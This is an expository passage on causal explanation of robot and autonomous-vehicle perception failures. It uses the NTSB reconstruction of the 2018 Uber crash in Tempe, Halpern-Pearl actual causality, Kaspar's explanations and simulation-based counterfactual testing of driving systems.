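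The usefulness of such a box depends on what "sensor data" means. If the box stores only the finished object list, anything the software missed will be missing from the record too. Raw readings allow engineers to run a new detector, and the scores below the threshold show whether the old one came close to detecting her. Track history shows whether the software detected her and then lost track of her. The version number is easy to overlook, but it matters because a company may update its software many times during an investigation, and an engineer who replays the readings through the wrong version will be testing different software from what the van was running.

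IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5. It gives separate grades for different groups that need information about the system, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. A buyer can specify a level for each group, and an assessor can check whether the system reaches it. Separate grades are useful because a care robot might explain itself fluently to its user but give an investigator no record to check the explanation against. The standard is voluntary and does not require any particular level.

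### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the system had perceived the woman. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

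| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
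| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but assigned no goal to an unknown object. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore perceived a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or heading along the next lane.

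At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system's limits allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard, looked for another path or waited for the operator to intervene. The operator received no alert when this delay began.

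When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Why "the car did not see her" is wrong

The radar registered the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, and the system tracked her until the impact. It reported no sensor failure during the trip. The cues it missed were that she was a pedestrian and, until the last moments, that she was moving into the SUV's path.

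An investigator who works back from the action first finds a fault in the decision rule, which withheld hard braking, and then faults in how the system predicted her path and classified her. None of these faults is in the sensors. A fair short account would be: "It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and lost the record of her movement each time. When it finally predicted a collision, its design held back hard braking." Someone who believed the simpler summary might install a better lidar and leave all these faults in place.

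Video from the SUV would have encouraged that mistake. In the recordings from two forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the SUV slowly towards a colleague who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle. The driver could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 m) away. The footage was good evidence that the woman was there, but it did not reliably show when someone could first have seen her.

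The NTSB could check Uber's data on the vehicle's motion because Volvo's control modules had recorded the motion separately. Investigators found that the two records agreed where they overlapped. They could not use the modules to check the classifications, for which they relied on data and a playback that Uber provided.

### What would have prevented it

Uber later tested its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that the newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This supports the claim that the newer software would have prevented the collision, although Uber ran the test itself and knew which case the software had to handle. The test does not show which change was responsible for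 the result. Among other changes, the newer software kept an object's history when its class changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and no longer delayed braking.

The claim "Had it recognised her as a pedestrian, it would have stopped" needs qualifying, because classifying her correctly for a moment would not have been enough. The software in use that night did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It might have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

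Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Apart from the delay, it was designed in that situation only to issue an alert and slow down gradually. The alert would have come a second earlier, at about the time the operator looked up.

Suppose Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a collision. The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22 m from the point of impact at that moment, travelling at 43 mph. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have needed about 27 m to stop it. If the brakes had reached that force instantly, the SUV would have hit her at about 18 mph. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been 30 mph or more. (These figures leave out the chance that a slower SUV would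 have given her time to walk clear.)

That chance mattered in Volvo's simulations. The SUV came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its emergency braking active. In 17, the SUV slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained a similar result on a closed course, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

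The software's errors explain why the SUV kept going, but the accident also depended on the operator's inattention. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

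### Recording and reporting since Tempe

At the time of the crash, US federal guidance listed data recording among twelve safety elements for automated vehicles, but companies did not have to follow it. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports help regulators learn of collisions, but finding a missed cue still depends on what the vehicle stored.

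On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Vehicles must carry a storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes that data available for oversight (UN News, 2026). One of the texts, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind every country in the underlying agreement that has not objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The United States does not belong to that agreement and works with a parallel text, on which NHTSA invited comments in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

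The recorder keeps two kinds of data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes time-stamped flags for events such as a collision, a severe system failure or an unexpected handover to a human. These flags can establish whether the system was driving. A triggering event also starts a more detailed recording, which helps investigators reconstruct what happened. The *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists vehicle dynamics and sensor information among the data in this recording.

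Two proposals made while the texts were in draft bear directly on missed cues. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) contains a February 2026 proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on how to record "detected objects". An object list would have shown the changing classifications in Tempe, but it would not reveal a person the detector missed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) contains a May proposal that would require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. Images can show a person the detector missed, though they are subject to the weakness that the Tempe footage exposed. The seven seconds before the event would have covered the first radar detection in Tempe. The seconds after an impact can also matter, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after hitting her.

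Suppliers to vehicle manufacturers want less recording. Their European association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing "excessive or non-essential" data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection has some force against storing every raw reading from every drive, but less against saving a few seconds around a collision, because a vehicle can hold recent data in a temporary buffer and overwrite it if nothing happens.

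A buffer that saves data only after a collision or a software fault doesn't keep a record of missed detections that harm nobody. If the van fails to detect a woman but she steps back onto the pavement in time, there is no collision, and the software reports no fault because it has detected none. To find such cases, a company has to sample ordinary drives and compare the camera's detections with those of a lidar or a better detector.

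## Working out what a rule-based robot would have done

An investigator who knows what the van's percept contained and where the woman was can calculate whether the van would have stopped had it detected her at 25 m. This is easiest when people can read the decision rule, as they can with the van's single threshold of 0.6. Deciding what to change before running the rule is harder.

### Three places to intervene

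An investigator can change the surroundings e, the sensor readings z(x, e) or the percept y, and then recompute each later step, up to the action π(y).

Suppose the woman stands on the pavement, 3 m to the left. This is an intervention on the *world*. The van drives past her without braking and there is no collision, but its perception may be no better than before. Her position affects whether there is a collision both through what the van detects and through whether she is in front of it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) separates such causal routes by holding the variables on one of them at their actual values. If the investigator moves the woman but keeps the van's percept as it was, the collision still disappears, so moving her does not test the van's software.

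To intervene on the *sensor reading*, the investigator leaves the woman and the sun where they were and replaces the camera's images with the ones it would have produced without glare. The investigator then runs the detector and the rule. If the detector's score passes 0.6 when the van is 15 m from the woman, the van brakes there and stops 3 m short of her. If the score passes 0.6 only at 10 m, perhaps because her coat is the colour of the road, the van still hits her, at about 4.5 m/s.

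A robot's *percept* is a stored value, so an engineer can overwrite it directly, bypassing both the camera and the detector. If the investigator enters a person into the percept from 25 m onwards, the van stops 13 m short of her. The entry has to persist, because a single-frame entry might make the van brake for a tenth of a second and then drive on. This kind of intervention takes extra theory when applied to people. Halpern and Pass extend the usual framework partly to handle claims such as "if Alice believed the vaccine was effective, she would take it".

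Therefore, even if the van would have stopped had it detected her, it might not have stopped without the glare. Inserting a detection tests only the van's decision rule and brakes. To show that glare caused the failure, the company also has to run the detector on images without glare.

An intervention changes nothing earlier in the causal chain, so the sun stays low when the investigator inserts a detection. Halpern and Pass contrast this with *backtracking*, in which the causal laws stay the same but earlier conditions may change to fit the supposition. Someone who thinks "if it had detected her, the sun must have been behind a cloud, so she would have seen the van coming" is backtracking. People often reason this way, so anyone giving the counterfactual should make clear that the sun is still low.

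### The definition of an actual cause

Under a common legal test, the "but for" test, glare caused a collision if the collision would not have happened without the glare. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Her throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Robots with backup sensors raise the same problem. If a van's lidar makes it stop just before its camera would have, the lidar caused the stop but does not pass the test.

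The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined *actual cause* for such cases. Their causal models contain *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, each with an equation that computes it from other variables. A *context* u fixes the exogenous variables, and the equations then determine the endogenous ones. The expression [X ← x] φ means that φ holds after an intervention sets X to x.

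Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, reviews two earlier versions of the definition and proposes a third. In the 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M and context u if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in M and u. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: The endogenous variables can be divided into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, with alternative values x′ for X and values w for W, such that
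  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Condition AC2(a) is a but-for test in a scenario that may differ from what happened. To test Suzy's throw, one can suppose that Billy did not throw, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. AC2(b) limits which scenarios are allowed, and this rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw does not break it.

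Halpern's 2015 version simplifies AC2 by allowing W to take only its actual values, so (b) follows automatically. According to Halpern and Pass, A is a cause of B if, given some fact C, B would not have happened but for A. For Suzy's throw, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

### Kaspar and the lion

Kaspar is a humanoid robot that works with autistic children. Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Kaspar Causally Explains*, illustrate the definition with a picture of a lion on a table in front of it. A teacher presses a button that shuts Kaspar's eyes, and wind from an open window blows the picture off the table. The model has three endogenous variables: KE is 1 if the eyes are shut, PS is 1 if the picture has fallen, and KS is 1 if Kaspar can see the lion. The last has the equation

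KS = 1 − max(KE, PS)

which gives four possible cases.

| Kaspar's eyes | Picture | Can Kaspar see the lion? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Fallen | No (what happened) |
| Open | Fallen | No |
| Shut | On the table | No |
| Open | On the table | Yes |

Neither fact is a but-for cause, because changing only one of them leaves Kaspar unable to see the lion. Araujo and colleagues use the older definition, under which each fact is a cause. The fallen picture satisfies AC1 because it did fall and Kaspar cannot see the lion. For AC2, W contains the eyes, which we suppose are open. With the picture back on the table, Kaspar sees the lion, so (a) holds. With the picture on the floor, Kaspar cannot see the lion whether its eyes are open or shut, so (b) holds too. AC3 holds because a single fact is minimal. The same argument works for the shut eyes. The two facts together are not a further cause, because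 the pair is not minimal.

Halpern's later definition gives a different result. When testing whether the fallen picture was a cause, it no longer allows us to suppose that the eyes were open, because they were in fact shut. Kaspar still wouldn't see the lion if only the picture were put back or only the eyes were opened. Changing both would let Kaspar see it, so the cause is that the eyes were shut *and* the picture had fallen, with each fact only part of that cause. Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest fire when a dropped match and a lightning strike would each have been enough to start it.

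The difference matters to someone who wants to fix the problem. A teacher who hears "I cannot see the lion because my eyes are shut" may open Kaspar's eyes and find that it still cannot see the lion. Similarly, if low sun and a dirty lens would each have hidden the woman from the van, cleaning the lens will not prevent a similar accident when the sun is low. The later definition fits the counterfactual an engineer needs, which is that the van would have detected her if the lens had been clean and the sun higher.

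The older verdict is closer to ordinary speech, which Halpern accepts is arguably a point in its favour. It is also still used. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which takes an autonomous car as its running example, treats each of several arsonists as an actual cause of a fire that any one of their matches would have started. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) also uses actual causality to explain the failures of an autonomous car. Readers of such analyses need to know which definition of "cause" each one uses.

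Araujo and colleagues also make a slip in stating the older definition. Their AC2(b) leaves out the part about Z′, which holds other variables at their actual values. The omission makes no difference to the lion example, but it would make Billy's throw count as a cause of the broken bottle. For the van with two sensors, it would make the camera count as a cause of a stop that the lidar had already caused.

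### How the model affects the verdict

Even after we choose a definition of cause, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose Kaspar's model has an extra variable for "the picture has fallen and the eyes are open", and Kaspar fails to see the lion if its eyes are shut or this variable is 1. The variable is actually 0, because the eyes are shut. If we hold it at 0 and open the eyes, the equations imply that Kaspar sees the lion. Under Halpern's own definition, the shut eyes are now the only cause, and the fallen picture is not part of any cause.

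Halpern considers this a feature, since a modeller who adds such a variable presumably cares how the outcome came about. But it also means that anyone who reports "the actual cause" of an accident should also publish the model.

Another weakness of AC2 affects claims about sensor readings. It requires only that *some* alternative value of X would have changed the outcome, however unlikely that value is. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. If Bob runs away and the bomb explodes, the definition counts his running away as a cause, because he could have stayed and entered the right code. Likewise, some image would almost certainly have pushed the van's detector above 0.6 at 25 m, so the camera's actual image counts as a cause almost automatically. Testing a specific alternative image, such as the same scene without glare, is more informative.

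### From causes to spoken explanations

Kaspar's actual sessions are games that practise *visual perspective taking*, the skill of working out what someone else can see, which many autistic children find difficult. In one game Kaspar asks to see an animal and the child shows it a picture. In others the child turns Kaspar's head towards the animal, spins a turntable with walls between the pictures, or finds the right face of a cube. An adult then asks the child whether Kaspar can see the animal, and Kaspar gives an explanation if the child answers wrongly.

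One model with ten variables covers all four games. Kaspar can see if it is awake, is not blindfolded and has nothing blocking its view. It can see the chosen animal if it can see, the animal is the right one, and the picture's sideways position, rotation, height and distance are all correct.

When Kaspar is asleep and the picture is also too far away, the program finds two causes. To avoid overwhelming the child, Kaspar mentions only one, chosen using a ranking that experts made in advance. The child can then correct that problem, and the program works out the causes again. If waking Kaspar is not enough, its next explanation can be that the picture is too far away. Repeating the process makes up for the weakness of the older definition, but someone reading an accident report can't correct one problem and then get another explanation.

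A human operator enters the values of the variables by pressing keys, and Kaspar's program computes the causes from them. Kaspar does not use its own sensors for this, so it can explain accurately what blocks its view only because the operator has supplied the facts.

Araujo and colleagues tested the explanations by showing 16 videos of them to 20 PhD students and staff at the researchers' two universities. The participants rated the explanations on a five-point scale for eight qualities, including whether they were understandable, complete and accurate. The average ratings were significantly above neutral for every quality and every video.

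These ratings show that participants liked the explanations, but not that they understood Kaspar better. Participants did not have to predict whether Kaspar would see the animal if someone moved it. The accuracy ratings also cannot establish that an explanation is true, because the study included no false explanations for comparison. Participants might have rated an explanation just as highly if it said the picture was too far away when the problem was its height.

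A later study, *Kaspar Explains* (Holthaus, Lakatos and colleagues, 2026), measured behaviour. Ten autistic children at a special needs school each went through phases with and without causal explanations, and they took more correct actions in the phases with explanations (p = 0.04). The sample is small, but this is more direct evidence of understanding than satisfaction ratings are.

### Searching a behaviour tree

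People wrote Kaspar's equations by hand. Love and colleagues' method for explaining robot decisions builds most of the model automatically from a *behaviour tree*, a common structure for controlling robots. A signal called a *tick* starts at the root of the tree and passes down through its branches from left to right. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action, then reports that it has succeeded, has failed or is still running. A *sequence* node works through its children as long as each one succeeds, and a *fallback* node does so as long as each one fails.

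The van's rule makes a small tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is there a person in the path with a confidence of at least 0.6?
    - Action: brake
  - Action: drive on

At 25 m the confidence is 0.35, so the condition fails. The sequence fails without reaching "brake", and the fallback moves on to "drive on".

The program turns such a tree into a causal model. For each node it creates one variable for whether the node ran and another for the result it returned, and for each action node a third for the decision it made. Many of the links between these variables follow from the tree's structure. For example, "brake" runs only if the condition before it succeeds. Engineers have to add the rest by specifying which facts about the robot's state each leaf reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another. The model keeps separate copies of a fact for different moments, so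 a decision can depend on the user's frustration and then change it without creating a loop.

While the robot runs, it also keeps an *episodic memory* of every change in its state and every result and action in the tree. When someone asks about a decision, the program replays this memory up to that moment, so the model contains the values the robot had then, not the ones it has when it answers.

The search begins with a fact, such as "the van did not brake", and a foil, such as "the van braked". The program keeps only the variables that could have affected the fact. It sets one of them to a different value, recomputes everything that depends on it, and checks whether the foil comes true. It repeats this for every alternative value of every variable, dividing continuous quantities into steps. If no single change makes the foil true, it tries changing two variables at once, then three, up to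 a set limit.

Each successful change produces a pair, with the actual value as the reason and the changed value as the counterfactual. For the van, the search finds two:

- It did not brake because the condition failed. If the condition had succeeded, it would have braked.
- It did not brake because the confidence was 0.35. If the confidence had been 0.6 or higher, it would have braked.

Applied to the lion, Love and colleagues' search would agree with Halpern's later definition. No single change lets Kaspar see the picture, so the search would move on to pairs and return the shut eyes and the fallen picture together. It would do less well with the two sensors, because it only changes variables, whereas AC2 also allows holding a variable at its actual value. If the lidar stopped the van just before the camera would have, the search would name both detections as the reason, although only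 the lidar's had any effect.

A user can then ask why the confidence was 0.35 rather than 0.6, and the memory allows the search to continue into earlier ticks. But the search can return glare as a cause only if an engineer has linked glare to confidence, and the result doesn't show the user when a link is missing. Love and colleagues show that without such a link, the search still returns other explanations but leaves out that cause and anything that led to it.

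### How well the search works

Love and colleagues tested their method by changing one variable at the start of a simulation and finding the first point where the robot behaved differently. They asked the program to explain the difference and checked whether its explanations included the variable they had changed. They made 1,800 comparisons using randomly generated trees. The change affected behaviour in 687 of them, and the program found the variable every time, in less than half a second.

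It also succeeded in all 196 usable runs of a simulated memory exercise with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 state variables, taking about half a second on average. Two language models given the same information found the variable in at most 53% of runs. They have 14 and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do.

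The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the simulations were deterministic and the search tries every single change, so it should always find the one that made the difference. The score is good evidence that the program builds and searches its model correctly, but not that the model matches a real robot in a real street. The scoring was also lenient, since a run counted as a success if the variable appeared anywhere in the list of explanations. In the memory exercise, the lists averaged about ten explanations, and the longest had 37.

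### A robot that looks for company

In an earlier project, described in *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024) searched over features that a robot perceives in the people around it. The robot's task is to start conversations in a public place. Its software estimates each person's pose from camera images, then works out how far away they are, how they are moving, whether they are looking at the robot, how engaged they are with it and whether they belong to a group. Simple rules use these features to choose an action and a person to direct it at.

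The search is for *critical influences*. A categorical variable, such as whether someone is walking towards the robot, is a critical influence if every other value would have led to a decision that fits the question. A quantity, such as distance, is one if there is a threshold beyond which every value would have led to such a decision. This test is stricter than AC2, which a single alternative value can satisfy, and it rules out explanations that depend on a lucky guess like Bob's.

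The researchers tried the system with a camera at the end of an office hallway, without a robot. In one scene with three people, the system decided to attract one person's attention. Asking "why?" produced eleven explanations. One was that the robot was not already busy, and another was that the chosen person was more than 1.25 m away. If that person had been closer, the robot would have acted as though it were already talking with them.

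Asking why the robot had not chosen a particular other person reduced the list to two. Asking why it had not tried to attract that person's attention produced no single-feature answers. One two-feature answer was that the person was not looking at the camera enough and the robot had very low confidence in its estimate of their pose.

*What Would I Do If...?*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, describes a simpler version on a robot in the entrance hall of a university building, where 92 visitors took part in a user study. The robot multiplies its confidence in each person's pose by that person's engagement to get a score, and greets the person with the highest score if it is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a visitor has an engagement of 0.8 but a confidence of only 0.3. The score is 0.24, so the robot addresses nobody in particular. It can explain that it was not confident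 in its detection of the visitor, and would have greeted them if its confidence had been higher (above 0.5, with these numbers). This is close to a missed-cue counterfactual, because the visitor was there but the robot only half detected them, much as the van half detected the woman.

### When the percept itself is wrong

These searches start from the percept and do not check whether it is accurate. Suppose a man looks at a poster behind the robot, the software takes him to be looking at the robot, and the robot greets him. The search might return "I greeted you because you were looking at me". The robot did act on that feature, but the man was not looking at the robot. The matching counterfactual is that the robot would have greeted someone else if he had not been looking at it. That is correct only as a statement about the percept.

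People the robot misses altogether are a harder problem. The model has variables for a person only if the robot detects them, so the search cannot change the distance or gaze of someone it missed. It will never return "had I detected the woman by the door, I would have greeted her". An engineer who knows from other evidence that she was there has to add her to the model by hand, and the answer may depend on the distance, gaze and confidence the engineer enters.

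*Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) still lists uncertainty as future work. It suggests that robots say "I thought you were frustrated", so that users can notice when the robot's view differs from their own. This may work well for a user who knows her own mood, but it is less help to the injured woman's brother, who was not in the street and cannot tell whether the van perceived the scene correctly.

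Han and colleagues examine the percept directly by intervening on possible faults. They list the possible conditions of the perception system, with δ₀ for a healthy system and δ₁ to δ_M for particular faults, and compute the results that a set of reliability tests would give under each. Setting a fault by intervention removes its dependence on the surroundings, so the calculation separates the fault's effects from those of the weather in which it tends to occur. An engineer can then compare these predictions with the tests' actual results.

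However, two different faults can trigger the same test, and Han and colleagues warn that this can lead to the wrong diagnosis. For example, either glare or a smeared lens might wash out the van's camera image. The engineer would need another test, such as taking a photograph with the camera facing away from the sun, to decide which fault to remove in the counterfactual.

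## Working out what a learned or fast-moving system would have done

If the company replaces the van's threshold of 0.6 with a trained neural network, an investigator has no such number to read and must run the network to find out what it would have done.

Even when the rule is readable, the van's movement makes the counterfactual harder to work out. If the van had braked earlier, then a tenth of a second later it would have been in a slightly different place with a different camera view, and its next percept and action might have differed too. The log covers only the drive that took place, so someone has to simulate what would have followed.

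### Braking and stopping

Even if the van would have braked, whether it would have avoided the collision depends on its speed, its delay and its grip on the road. Suppose the van travels at speed v, takes a time t to apply its brakes after a detection, and then slows at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is

s = v·t + v² / (2a)

If it detects a person at a distance d that is shorter than s, and the brakes take hold before it reaches her, it hits her at a speed of

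√(v² − 2a(d − v·t))

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the van covers 5 m before it starts to slow and 10 m while slowing, so it needs 15 m to stop. If it detects the woman at 25 m, it stops with 10 m to spare. If it detects her at 12 m, it has 7 m for braking and hits her at √(100 − 70), or about 5.5 m/s. If it detects her at 8 m, it has 3 m for braking and hits her at √(100 − 30), or about 8.4 m/s.

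"Had it detected her at 12 m, it would have braked" is therefore true, but a listener will probably take it to mean that she would have been unhurt. A fuller version is that the van would still have hit her, but at 5.5 m/s instead of 8.4 m/s. At the lower speed, the van has less than half the kinetic energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. The formula treats her as standing still, but this matters little here because braking from 12 m instead of 8 m delays the impact by less than 0.2 s, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 25 cm in that time.

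The conclusion can depend on the delay. With a delay of 0.2 s, the van would need only 12 m, so detection at 12 m would have been just enough. Half a second is more realistic if the tracker needs several detections in a row before it reports an object.

The delay can also depend on what the software perceived earlier. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from a following car's perception data. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 s, emergency braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. At 10 m/s, a car travels 6 m in an extra 0.6 s.

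### Inserting objects into the percept

An investigator who cannot interpret a planner's internal workings can still add an object to its input and see whether its action changes. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this systematically in *Check Your Blind Spots*. They aim to save computing power by examining at high resolution only the parts of an image where an overlooked object would matter.

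A detector first processes a low-resolution image, and the planner chooses an action. The program then places a hypothetical vehicle-sized object at each point of a grid on the road and checks whether the action would change. The places where it would change make up the *decision-sensitivity field*:

Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S) }

Here S is the percept, π is the planner, and oₓ is a hypothetical object whose position and motion are x. Each member of the set gives a missed-cue counterfactual, which states that the planner would have acted differently if it had received an object here. The field can be computed without evidence that anything is there, so it covers objects the detector missed completely.

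The program also finds the *support*, a set of detections that is enough to keep the current action. This set is close to a list of explicit reasons. Deleting detections one at a time would not find it, because if there are two cars ahead and each is enough to cause hard braking, deleting either detection changes nothing, just as the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws her rock.

A formula gives the field directly for a simple braking rule, but if nobody can inspect the planner, the program has to rerun it for each hypothetical object. Pham Cong and colleagues tested this on 12,146 scenes with a planner called PDM-Closed. In 97.2% of the scenes, their procedure chose a path within 0.5 m of the one the planner would have chosen with the whole image at higher resolution, compared with 91.2% when using the low-resolution image alone. This is good evidence that the field identifies places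 that affect the planner's choice of path, although nobody has tested it as an explanation of an accident.

The grid uses objects of one size that approach at one speed, so it can miss cases where only a slower or smaller object would change the action. It also adds objects one at a time, so it can miss cases where two objects might change the action together but not separately.

A planner's memory complicates such tests. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares what planners do in 1,440 recorded situations when given accurate object tracks, the tracks a low-compute detector would report, and those a better detector would report. The planner PDM-Closed carries information from one moment to the next, so the researchers built a fresh copy for each run. An accident investigator must also restore the memory the planner had at 25 m, because otherwise the test shows what the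 van would do if it had only just started up.

The same study suggests that a missed object is not always the cause of what happens next. The choice of detector changed PDM-Closed's safety score in 45 of the situations. When the researchers discarded detections that matched no recorded object, so that the detectors could differ only in what they missed, the number fell to 6.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

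A network's response to an edited input is informative only if the input resembles those it was trained on. If a planner receives only an object list, an investigator can add a person to the list without making the input inconsistent. But a decoder such as Waymo's also receives embeddings. If the investigator changes only the list, the decoder gets a list with a person on it and embeddings of an empty road, a combination that a real detection would never produce. Its response may not match how it would respond to a real detection.

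One way to avoid this is to edit the camera image and have the van's own software compute both the list and the embeddings from it. The detector may respond to a hard edge or a wrong shadow that a person would overlook, so the edited image has to be realistic in those details too.

Simulators that reconstruct real drives have a milder form of this problem. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and renders new camera images and lidar readings from it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the learned driving system UniAD scored 0.380 for detecting objects in the real images, 0.265 in images rendered from the recorded path, and 0.242 in images rendered from 3 m to the side. Most of the loss came from the rendering itself, so a simulated van might miss the woman only because the image is artificial.

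An investigator can test for this by rerunning the drive with nothing changed. If the detector's score for the woman does not stay near 0.35 until the van is 8 m away, the simulation has not reproduced the accident, and the investigator has little reason to trust its results for earlier braking. Passing the test is necessary but not enough, because no camera took the image without glare.

*AETHER* also marks each simulation step as trusted or not. A step is trusted if the car is within 10 degrees of its recorded heading and close enough to its recorded path that the driving system's detection score doesn't drop much. A van that brakes in a straight line stays on its recorded path and changes only its timing, so "why did it not brake?" is easier to answer by simulation than "why did it not swerve?".

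### Running the drive again

In an *open-loop* test, the system receives recorded inputs whatever it does, while in a *closed-loop* test its actions affect its next inputs. To rerun the van's drive in a closed loop, the simulator renders what the sensors would read, the van's software produces a percept and an action, and a vehicle model computes where the van moves. The other road users then respond, and the cycle repeats.

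Open-loop tests are easier to run but leave out the van's chance to recover. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that replanning can compensate for some perception errors, so a test without feedback cannot show which errors would be dangerous. Open-loop predictions also hold only briefly after the change being tested. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier. It limits its open-loop answer to about the first second after the change, because other road users need roughly that long to react. If the van detects the woman at 25 m, it takes 2.5 s to stop, so its counterfactual needs a simulation in which others can react.

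Many simulations do not allow this. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. If a car was close behind the van and the simulator keeps it on its recorded path, the car will hit the van when the van brakes early. The investigator might then conclude that detecting the woman would only have caused a different accident. Li and colleagues found that replaying recorded traffic inflates collision rates but undercounts the collisions that the tested car causes.

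In their own simulator, vehicles follow their recorded course and brake only when something blocks them. Pedestrians decide when to step into the road based on the gap in traffic, how long they have waited, whether there is a crossing and whether the approaching vehicle is yielding. The researchers fitted most of this model to recorded crossings, but few vehicles in their data yielded, so they assumed how strongly yielding affects pedestrians. A counterfactual in which the van brakes earlier depends on that assumption, because the van is then yielding, so an investigator should test different values for the effect.

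### Which obstacles made the difference

Two papers from 2026 apply actual causality, which Halpern and Pearl defined for systems with known equations, to cars whose controller is a neural network. Both papers treat the car as a black box, change the scene and rerun the simulation.

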